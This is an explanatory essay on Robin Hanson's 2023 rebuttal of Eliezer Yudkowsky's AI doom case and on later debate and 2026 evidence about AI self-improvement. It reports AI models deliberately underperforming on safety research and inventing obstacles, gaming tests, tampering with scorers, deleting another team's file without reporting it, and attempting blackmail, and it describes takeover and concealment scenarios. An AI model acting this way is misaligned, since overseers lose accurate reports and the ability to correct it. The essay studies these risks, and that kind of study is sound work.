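# Robin Hanson's 2023 Bankless interview against Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for AI doom

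## The two interviews and the dispute behind them

In April 2023 the economist Robin Hanson went on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency and internet finance, to explain why he did not expect artificial intelligence (AI) to kill everyone. Two months earlier the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had told the same hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, that it would. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this since 2008, and the two episodes brought their disagreement to listeners who mostly followed the show for cryptocurrency.

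Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and the community blog LessWrong. He defends a strong version of the doom case, the argument that advanced AI built with anything like present methods will probably kill all humans. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and in 2023 was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. In the Bankless transcript, he describes himself as conventional in his methods and weird in his topics, since he applies standard tools to important questions that few people work on. Yudkowsky's interview was Adams and Hoffman's first episode on AI, and Adams admitted that he knew too little to dispute Yudkowsky's claims.

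### Yudkowsky's case in February 2023

The hosts opened with ChatGPT, then a few months old. Yudkowsky told them it was not smart enough to be dangerous, but he worried about its successors. The *Full Transcript* covers the interview and a later question session with listeners.

Yudkowsky describes intelligence as varying in generality. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at a hive and imagine a dam shaped like a honeycomb. Human brains evolved on the savanna, yet people used them to reach the moon. He sees no reason why the range should stop at humans. He places superintelligence far beyond them and defines it as a system that beats every individual human, and human civilization as a whole, at all cognitive tasks. He compared its edge over humanity on every subject to the edge that the stock market and the chess engine Stockfish have in their own fields. An ordinary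 investor cannot reliably do better than the market's price for Microsoft shares, because the price already reflects whatever that investor knows, and nobody can improve on a Stockfish move without consulting a stronger engine.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a research laboratory might get ten times as much money to spend on chips, find a new algorithm, or finally get last year's to work well. The system it builds then passes some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and the gains compound. Yudkowsky cited the board game Go as evidence that this could happen fast. Within about a year, programs went from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion, and the later AlphaGo Zero learned the game in days without studying any human games. None of these programs was redesigning itself. The example is a fair reply to the view that machines must linger at human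 level. It is weaker evidence about how fast a system could get better at everything, since Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Much of the rest of Yudkowsky's case depends on what he said about goals. He has in mind an agent, which makes plans to pursue its own goals, rather than a tool, which does a set task. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or humanity want, and Yudkowsky holds that nobody knows how to achieve this. Engineers train today's models by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs score well. In his view, this produces the behavior they reward in the situations they train on, but does not let them choose what the system will pursue in other situations.

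Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. For millions of generations natural selection favored only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who had no idea what a gene was. They had drives, such as a liking for sex and for sugar, fat and salt, that tended to lead to offspring in their ancestors' world. In the modern world, people with the same drives use condoms and eat ice cream. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to leave a similar gap, possibly a worse one, between the goal engineers train for and the goals they get. Human evolution is a single case, and he granted that it differs from gradient descent. But it does show that optimizing hard for one thing does not guarantee a mind that wants that thing, which is all he needs from it.

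Yudkowsky thought nobody could get a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, down to the level of its cells, without destroying the world. He used this as his test rather than asking for a machine with refined morals. Hoffman relayed a suggestion from listeners that AIs trained on human writing would also absorb human values. Yudkowsky called this "a distant glimmer of hope". He agreed that an AI that predicts people well probably understands some things about them, but said no one has an obvious way to locate human morality inside that understanding and use it to direct the system's plans.

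Yudkowsky argued that an AI with the wrong goals could cause human extinction through indifference, without any malice. If its goals didn't involve people, he told the hosts, "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else." He could not predict what a superintelligence would do, just as he could not predict the next move of the chess engine Stockfish, but he could predict that Stockfish would win. By the same reasoning, a world with living people in it would be one that the AI could still improve by its own standards.

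Adams later asked why a superintelligence would not simply leave Earth. Yudkowsky replied that it could, but that using up the Earth's accessible energy on the way out would let it start colonizing the universe slightly earlier. He conceded that a very small amount of care for humans would be enough to save them, but he thought installing that small amount was the same engineering problem as installing complete care. The concession is important because an AI with the wrong goals would then cause extinction only if those goals included almost no care for humans.

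Yudkowsky also described how a smart system might kill everyone. It would act in secret, and could email instructions to laboratories that make DNA to order, pay someone to mix the results, and so build microscopic machines that multiply in the open air until everyone drops dead at once. He said he could think of this plan himself, so anything smarter could presumably do better. Hoffman objected that the argument relies on technology nobody has yet. Yudkowsky answered that inventing technology is what intelligence is for. It is reasonable to expect intelligence to produce new technology, but his answer leaves open how much experimentation and time that would take.

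Yudkowsky's outlook is so bleak because he sees no chance to learn from mistakes. Researchers in a new field usually start out optimistic, fail repeatedly and discover why their problem is hard, but he argued that the first serious failure with superintelligence would kill everyone. In his view, good AIs cannot defend people against bad ones because nobody can make a good one. He also thought that asking an AI to solve alignment would not help, since people could trust its answer only if it were already aligned. On regulation, he compared AI to nuclear weapons that anyone can make out of laundry detergent. They produce gold until one grows too large and ignites the atmosphere, and no one can calculate how large is too large. He predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people, so no disaster of that size would serve as a warning. He would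 not give a date, though he mentioned three years and fifteen as possibilities and thought fifty unlikely. He said that he might be wrong about something and that his hope was not literally zero.

### The hosts invite Hanson

Adams and Hoffman had planned to end the February episode on how AI and crypto might intersect, but dropped the idea partway through because it no longer seemed to matter. In the introduction they recorded afterwards, Adams warned listeners to stay away if they were not ready for an existential crisis, and compared himself to a patient whose doctor has just told him he is terminally ill. Near the end of the interview, he had asked which other doctors they should consult. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as his main technical opponent, and a little later mentioned Hanson.

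In April the hosts still spoke of "existential dread", and they presented the new episode as a sequel that would tell the rest of the story. Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023) came out in early access on 15 April, and the general release followed on 17 April as *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023). Both versions run about 100 minutes. After the introductions and advertisements, the argument about AI takes up most of the first hour. The conversation then turns to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and then to civilizations that stay in one place and those that keep expanding through space, which Hanson calls quiet and grabby. The episode ends with a few minutes on crypto.

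About twelve minutes in, Adams told Hanson, "I know you haven't had a chance to go through that episode." Hanson was therefore answering the position he knew from years of debate, and his account of it differs in places from what Yudkowsky said in February. Hanson's reconstruction begins with an unremarkable AI, one of many, that happens on a wonderful way to improve itself, whereas Yudkowsky's version began with a well-funded laboratory making a leap. Hanson also did not discuss the strawberry example on Bankless, although he did in another interview, which the commentator Richard Hanania arranged after watching Yudkowsky's episode.

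### The debate of 2008 and the later replies

Hanson knew Yudkowsky's position from posts they had exchanged on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, which MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They debated foom, a sudden explosion in one AI system's power, driven by self-improvement, that leaves it stronger than the rest of the world together. Haggstrom (2013), writing about the book, describes a spiral of AIs building smarter AIs that could run its course in weeks or even hours. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the main gains to itself, and expands suddenly once it can undercut most industries. He wrote that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw how computer tools could speed the making of better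 tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones, and asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently. Yudkowsky thought the better precedent was the human brain, which did take over. He attributed the difference largely to how quickly an improver's output becomes an input to further improvement, which he thought would happen far faster in a self-improving AI than in Engelbart's laboratory.

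In February 2023 Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position in their debate than his own was, and added that Hanson did not see it that way. He did not give details, so the remark is evidence of his confidence more than of who was right.

Yudkowsky seems to have published no direct reply to Hanson's Bankless episode. Hanania says in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he invited Yudkowsky to debate Hanson and got no response. Hanson appeared there alone and put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1%. An early reaction to the Bankless episode, *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future*, appeared on the blog New Savanna on 17 April 2023. The post doesn't test Hanson's case, because its writer already thought AI doom "more mythical than real" and offered no detailed assessment.

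People who expect doom have mostly responded to Hanson's essays, which make the same arguments as the podcast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies to a post in which he restated his position, and readers debated his essay of the same month under the link post *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). In 2024 Liron Shapira, who hosts an AI doom debate show, argued with Hanson in person. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira describes their conversation as a continuation of the 2008 debate and gives his own estimate of doom as around 50% and Hanson's as under 1%. None of these replies is a response to the podcast itself.

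### Two different fears

When Adams asked whether we are all going to die, Hanson began with fear of the long-run future in general. He said that most people rarely think about where civilization is heading over the long run, and that many would imagine futures that scare them if made to think about it. He accepted that fear as reasonable but wanted to separate it from "the particular extra fear" that AI will kill us all soon.

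The second fear Hanson discussed on Bankless is foom, in which one computer system undergoes a specific event, possibly within the next few years, and everyone dies. He considered this unlikely because it requires many separate assumptions to all be true. The first fear requires no such event. He argued that values have changed enormously over the past thousand years, and that anyone who projects that trend forward should expect successors, including artificial ones, to have different aims from ours. He agreed that alignment looks hard if it means guaranteeing that distant generations will believe and do exactly what we want, and he thought history had already shown this.

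He also insisted that the two futures have more in common than the hosts supposed. In both, powerful successors have different values and violence is possible. The futures differ in how fast change comes, whether power ends up with a single agent or with millions, how far values drift, and whether the successors respect property rights. Yudkowsky's scenario is at the extreme on all four.

The split is useful because someone can easily accept that the future will be strange and come away thinking that foom is likely. But it does not cover every case. Hanson asked what would happen if a million years of change arrived in a hundred, which would bring the long-run fear within a few lifetimes. A commenter on *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* noted that many worries about AI involve a slow takeoff with no foom at all. Someone who expects many AIs, improving over a decade, to kill people anyway would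 take no comfort in foom being improbable.

Evolution also fits awkwardly into Hanson's distinction. Adams suggested to him that humans are an example of what Yudkowsky fears, since natural selection produced them but they went on to pursue other ends. Hanson treated this as a case of long-run change, in which descendants drift. For Yudkowsky, though, the example was about how an optimizing process such as training can fail to instill its target in the thing it is building, which could happen in a single system next year. Hanson cannot answer that concern with his distinction alone, so much of his case depends on how improbable the foom scenario is. When he asked the hosts which fear they wanted to discuss first, Adams chose the assumptions behind foom.

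## Could one AI outgrow all others before its owners noticed?

Hanson told the story of foom on Bankless one step at a time, pointing out at each step what had to be true for the story to go on. It begins with an ordinary AI system whose owners test it and use it for some job. Somebody then assigns it the task of improving itself. People have tried this, he said, and it usually doesn't work very well. From there the story needs eight assumptions:

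1. The system finds an improvement so large that it becomes better at improving itself than all the other AI systems in the world put together.
2. The improvement helps with a very wide range of tasks, although most innovations help with only a few.
3. The gains continue over many orders of magnitude. Hanson suggested ten, which is a factor of ten billion.
4. The owners don't notice, or they see changes and misread them.
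5. The system becomes able to hide what it is doing, or to break free and resist anyone who tries to stop it.
6. At some point it turns from a tool into an agent.
7. Its goals change radically.
8. It has no serious internal conflicts, even when it is more powerful than the rest of the world.

Hanson gave the hosts no probability for any single assumption, so the figures here are only illustrations. If the eight assumptions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be about 0.4%. At 80% each, it would be 17%, and at 90%, it would be 43%. A long list therefore makes a scenario very improbable only if the items on it are quite doubtful.

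Each item also has to be doubtful on its own, and some of Hanson's are closely linked. He told the hosts that the main reason to imagine very fast growth is to make it plausible that the owners miss it. In their 2024 debate, Shapira argued that someone who grants that a system with the wrong goals has improved by orders of magnitude has already granted most of what it means for monitoring to have failed. The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of the first assumption, then the chance of the second if the first is true, and so on. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the other seven has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the total is 24%, about sixty times the figure for eight independent coin flips. But the whole scenario can never be more likely than its least likely part, so someone who gives the giant jump a chance of one in 200 can accept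 everything else on the list and still give the scenario only half a percent.

Yudkowsky had already objected to this style of argument in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, while Silver's method implied 25%. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way fail to imagine how much passing the early stages would change their minds about the later ones, overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage, and avoid probabilities like 95%, so that a long enough list can make anything look impossible. Some readers disliked the word "fallacy", since the method is valid if the probabilities are right. One participant in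 the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

The warning about other routes applies best to Hanson. His story starts with an unremarkable system, but a leading laboratory could make the leap instead, as in Yudkowsky's February version. His fourth assumption is also unnecessary if the owners notice the growth and continue anyway.

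Hanson put the chance of the foom scenario at "much less than one percent" in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay Quillette published the same month as the podcast. He argued that advances are rarely very lumpy and rarely improve abilities broadly, that powerful techniques rarely stay secret within one project for long, and that a technique with all three features is rarer still. An estimate that low is easiest to defend if the jump itself is extremely unlikely.

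### Small steps and large jumps

Hanson's first reason for doubting the jump is that most innovation, in human history and in biology, has come in small steps. He argues in the Quillette essay that this held even during the industrial revolution and the computer age, when progress was fast but seldom came in one large jump. His second reason is competition. The system in his story starts out about as capable as many others, so its owners could use thousands of other AIs against it if they saw a problem early. Since AI systems are improving anyway, a new method would have to improve this one much faster than the rest before it stood out.

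The record of self-improvement methods up to 2023 supported Hanson. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope listed about a dozen approaches that sound alarming, including networks that edit their own weights and learned optimizers that optimize themselves. He wrote that most of them did not work very well, and that progress toward general AI looked fast but smooth.

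Hanson's third reason comes from economic history. In the post that prompted *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three transitions to faster growth. If the pattern continues, he expects another within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. It would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought a decade was plenty of time for the usual testing of big computer systems to reveal alignment problems. He granted that each past transition probably came from a single underlying innovation, which is a large concession to people who believe in jumps. But he wrote that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that in each case large parts of the world grew together, rather than one tiny part suddenly exterminating the rest.

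In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira could not see what rule allows this kind of extrapolation. He asked readers to imagine that the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York, and to predict whether humanity would go extinct. A sensible person would work out what that much energy does, and nobody would object that economic transitions take years while an explosion takes minutes. Shapira suspected that people can tell whether a trend is relevant only after they have analyzed the mechanism, and that the trend adds little by then.

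Hanson seems to have answered in the comments, since one commenter defended "my estimating rates from historical trends". The commenter complained that Shapira had appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve. Shapira apparently replied that the space of possible AIs contains designs that can plan a way to almost any outcome. He thought these designs were probably simple and saw no reason why the path to the first of them should be long.

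The bomb example shows that a well-understood mechanism should override a trend. But physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, and nobody in 2023 had a comparable theory of how fast an AI could improve itself. Shapira's claim that the designs are simple doesn't provide one, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. Hanson's estimate of a decade is also weak, because he projects it from only three earlier transitions, and the real figure could easily be much shorter or longer.

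### Human evolution as a counterexample

The example of human evolution that Adams gave Hanson is also a precedent for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, since humans count as a superintelligence compared with other animals and took over. Hanson's reply was about long-run change and did not address speed. Pope (2023) had addressed it a few days earlier in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden surge in what AI systems can do, like the one our ancestors went through.

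Pope attributes the human surge to culture, which let children inherit some of what their parents had learned. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning is passed on, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes.

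AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so Pope sees no untapped reserve billions of times larger than what they already use that a new method could release. If he is right, the human case is no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

Among the replies to his post, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that he goes too far when he says nobody should cite evolution at all. That standard would rule out almost every argument from precedent whose mechanism people understand. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* criticizes part of his account as misleading about evolutionary history. These objections weaken his strongest conclusion, but the difference he describes between evolution and AI training is real, and anyone who cites humans as a precedent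 needs to say what reserve an AI would draw on.

Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. He thought progress might speed up sharply around the time AIs contribute more than humans to AI research, though less abruptly than in the human case and with more chance to experiment along the way.

### The 2024 debate

In their 2024 debate, Hanson and Shapira disagreed about what intelligence is. Shapira thinks of it as a single quantity, the power to steer the world toward a chosen outcome, and thinks one mind could have far more of it than humans do. Hanson thinks that abilities come mainly from innovations that a whole culture accumulates and spreads. He pointed out that humans had large brains for roughly half a million years before progress took off, so brains cannot be the whole explanation.

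Shapira answered that it seemed odd to credit culture with Einstein's development of special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. He also argued that if the spread of innovations matters more than their invention, as Hanson believes, then a giant AI has an enormous advantage, because one part of it can pass a discovery to another in under a millisecond. That would remove one important limit on growth, but it would not make experiments run faster or chips easier to manufacture.

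They also disagreed about warning signs. Hanson tracks how many human jobs machines take over. On that measure, he thought AI as capable as humans might be a century away, and he expected displacement to pick up before there was serious danger. Shapira compared this to a species of tiger that waits for the industrial revolution before it starts adapting to humans. Tigers adapt through natural selection, which is far too slow to respond to factories. People can respond much faster, but Hanson's warning sign could still come late, because companies may take years to reorganize their work around an AI that can already do it.

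Shapira still put the probability of doom at 50% in 2026. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he applies that estimate to the years up to 2050 and defines doom as any permanent loss of more than 99% of the future's value, which is broader than extinction. His 10% estimate for foom covers only the next year or two, so it isn't directly comparable to Hanson's estimate of less than 1%, which has no such time limit.

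### AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research, which Pope had left open as a route to a fast takeoff. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and humans supervised the work.

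METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found rapid progress on several measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) tracks time horizons, meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) uses data from OpenAI on how badly OpenAI's base models predict unseen text. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

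METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

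This is evidence against the view that AI can't speed up its own development, but it falls far short of Hanson's first assumption, in which one system becomes better at improving itself than all others combined. The speedup also seems to have come from many changes at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the same few months, developers were also using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration.

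Current models also seem weak at the kind of discovery that foom requires. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two of them to invent a training method as good as one humans had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

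Competition has so far looked much as Hanson expected. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, the model set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above the previous high. By November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed ones.

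A lead of a few months is reassuring only if growth stays moderate. If a system's abilities doubled every 3.6 months, a three-month lead would amount to less than one doubling. If they doubled every week, it would amount to thirteen doublings, a factor of more than 8,000. Rivals might speed up too, but they would have to do so almost immediately. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also doubted that the market would stay crowded. The commenter argued that three to five products dominate most kinds of software, and thought one AI would probably end up with at least 40% of the market.

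### Would the owners notice?

Hanson argues that AI companies have an incentive to detect such growth. In the Quillette essay, he wrote that they monitor their systems in great detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their products cause. A comment on Shapira's post, again evidently Hanson's, added that superintelligence can't explain why the owners miss the early growth, because the system becomes superintelligent only after that growth has happened.

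Another commenter replied that ordinary ignorance would be enough to keep the owners from noticing. In early 2023 developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop a training run that crossed a threshold. Hanson, or someone arguing his side, answered that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely and would soon notice customers leaving. The other commenter did not expect a hostile AI to hurt sales before it was ready to take over. That reply is convincing on this narrow point, because revenue reveals failures that customers can see.

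Software bugs are a partial precedent. A third commenter cited Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that much of the internet relied on, which went undiscovered for about two years, and Log4Shell, which went undiscovered for about seven. But neither flaw was growing, and a system that improves by many orders of magnitude should be easier to spot than one bad line of code, especially if it uses more and more computing power.

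Evidence from 2026 suggests owners notice growth better than misbehavior. Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude leads, and it let METR study the acceleration. Growth can still be hard to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

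Misbehavior is harder to catch. A study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but the company's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

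Hanson's answer to deception was to test systems in unusual situations. Work that METR published in November 2026 makes this look less dependable. METR examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognizes an alignment test could behave well only while the test lasts.

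Owners who notice might still decide to continue. The commenter who stressed ignorance imagined a company whose safeguards halt a training run. The model then seems fine in tests and is clearly better than anything before it, so management resumes training. Hanson assumed that owners who saw enormous improvement would worry, and might pause the system or try variations until they understood it. But companies now want AI to speed up their research, so they could see a sudden improvement as success. Noticing it would still give them, and anyone they told, a chance to intervene while the system was weak enough to stop.

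## Would AIs have goals of their own, and would they kill for them?

Even if one system did outgrow all the others before its owners noticed, doom would still require it to be an agent, to want something that conflicts with human survival, and to have no reason to leave people alone. Hanson disputed the first two conditions fairly quickly on Bankless. His most original argument concerns the third, and it applies even to AIs that care nothing about us.

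### Tools and agents

On Bankless, Hanson described an agent as a system that thinks of itself as someone with a history, goals and a plan for its own future. Most AI systems are nothing like this, he said. An observer can attribute goals to any system, and can infer from a self-driving taxi's routes how it trades speed against safety. But those goals cover only the situations the taxi meets, so they can't be used to predict what it would do as a mountain climber. His main example was a route planner, which would probably still only plan routes even if it became superhuman at getting cars from A to B. He accepted that systems designed for one purpose can turn into something quite different, but thought this was rare.

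Hanson took his broader view of an AI economy from his old friend Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. By Hanson's account, Drexler argues that an advanced economy could run on AIs that each do a fairly narrow job, much as today's firms each supply particular things. Those firms could become superhuman at their work without acquiring ambitions for the whole world. Hanson granted that some owners would build general agents on purpose, but he said they would know what they had built and would presumably account for that when testing and monitoring it.

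Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that a superintelligent system that doesn't look like an agent must still contain a part that works like one, so a small modification would turn it into an agent. He gave little argument for this, and it is doubtful for a specialist such as a route planner. It is much more plausible for a system that can answer almost any question, because a user can ask it what to do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A reader of Hanson's Quillette essay made this point in 2023, predicting that once companies let outside programs call models like GPT-4, people would easily build agents by doing so repeatedly.

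Developers went on to do roughly that. By November 2026, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, described collaborating agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. Companies now train one general model and use it for many different jobs, nearly the reverse of Drexler's economy. Agency is therefore no longer an unlikely assumption. Hanson's second point still holds, because the owners of these systems know they are running agents. Most of the agents also work on an assigned task and then stop, which falls well short of planning for a future of their own.

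### Do an AI's goals have to change?

In Hanson's version of the story, the AI is presumably friendly at first, then modifies itself repeatedly until its goals are arbitrarily different from the originals. He wrote in his Quillette essay that it isn't obvious why values would typically change so much as a system grows.

One reader of the essay answered that the doom case doesn't need this step, since an AI may be misaligned before it becomes powerful. A weak system with the wrong goals could behave well because misbehaving would get it shut down, or because it hasn't yet faced a situation where the difference shows. Its behavior would change once it grew stronger, even though its goals stayed the same. This removes an assumption from Hanson's list, but people who expect doom would then have to explain why the goals would be wrong from the start. Another reader thought GPT-4 was clearly aligned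 compared with the raw model it was made from, and doubted that this was all deception.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares repeat Yudkowsky's argument from Bankless that developers can't choose what an AI will pursue. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained. Their main analogy is again evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce the peacock's tail.

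In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarized the book's argument on the day it was published. In his paraphrase, knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want outside that training. This version is closer to the reader's objection than to his 2023 account, because it requires only that an AI's goals be unpredictable.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers almost no evidence for this. The three founded Mechanize, a startup working to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. They report that the chapter containing the main argument devotes about 800 words to a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 to an imaginary company and its AI, Mink, but cites effectively no research on real systems.

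The book's online appendix lists real cases, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users into delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares regard these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behavior is rare and recognizably human, since Hitler was a real person.

That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can be dangerous without being alien. A reader of their essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

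Their objection to the analogy with evolution is stronger. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think training an AI is more like the way a person learns. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This comparison has limits, since evolution prepared human brains for social life, but it still undermines the inference from peacocks to AI.

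Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making their theory impossible to test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that friendly behavior is weak evidence of friendly goals, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly, and most goals that could produce such behavior would turn out badly if an AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody concludes from this that the coworker is trying to poison them.

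People have a lot of experience with coworkers and none with AIs that could take over the world, so some extra caution makes sense. But the cookie example shows that counting conceivable goals establishes very little unless training picks among them almost at random, and the book needs to give a reason to think it does.

### What cheating reveals about goals

Some of the evidence the book lacks comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a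 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among the 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, and for Claude Opus 5.5 the range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

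These results support the milder half of the book's argument. Developers don't reliably get agents that do what users want, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. But results vary enormously between models, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI's preferences will end up wrong however it is trained.

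The rates are much weaker evidence about lasting goals. An agent that deletes a colleague's file may have no goal beyond finishing the task, and an agent may score low partly because it can recognize a test. The rates also don't measure other kinds of misbehavior, such as the covert underperformance OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra.

There is some evidence that cheating carries over to new situations. According to Faisal, Anthropic research published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment. When Vaid gave agents a new problem after they had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. Habits that carry over are closer to goals than isolated shortcuts are, but a habit of cheating is still far from a plan to remove humanity.

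### The retiree argument

Hanson's answer to the remaining premise grants that AIs may become agents and want very different things from us. He then asks why they would bother to kill anyone. His argument starts from how people treat the retired:

1. Working people could kill retirees and take their savings. Retirees are too weak to prevent it, and they no longer produce much that others need.
2. Working people hold back because the laws that protect retirees' property also protect everyone else's.
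3. Robbing retirees would threaten those laws, and everyone left would have to wonder who was next.
4. A world of many AIs with conflicting goals would also need some way to keep the peace among the AIs.
5. Those AIs could plausibly rely on the same legal institutions in dealing with one another as in dealing with humans.

If all this is right, AIs have a selfish reason to leave humans alone. People would lose their jobs and live on their savings in what Hanson called their "retirement corner", while the AIs got on with other things. Hanson didn't guarantee this outcome. He said a violent revolution has always been possible, but that such revolutions are rare and we roughly understand why. His argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on solving alignment. Yudkowsky had told the hosts that a very small amount of care for humans would save them, but Hanson's argument doesn't require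 AIs to care about humans at all.

A single dominant AI would lack this restraint because it would have no retaliation to fear, so it could take whatever it wanted. Hanson thought this mattered more than the difference in goals, which is why so much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky depends on foom.

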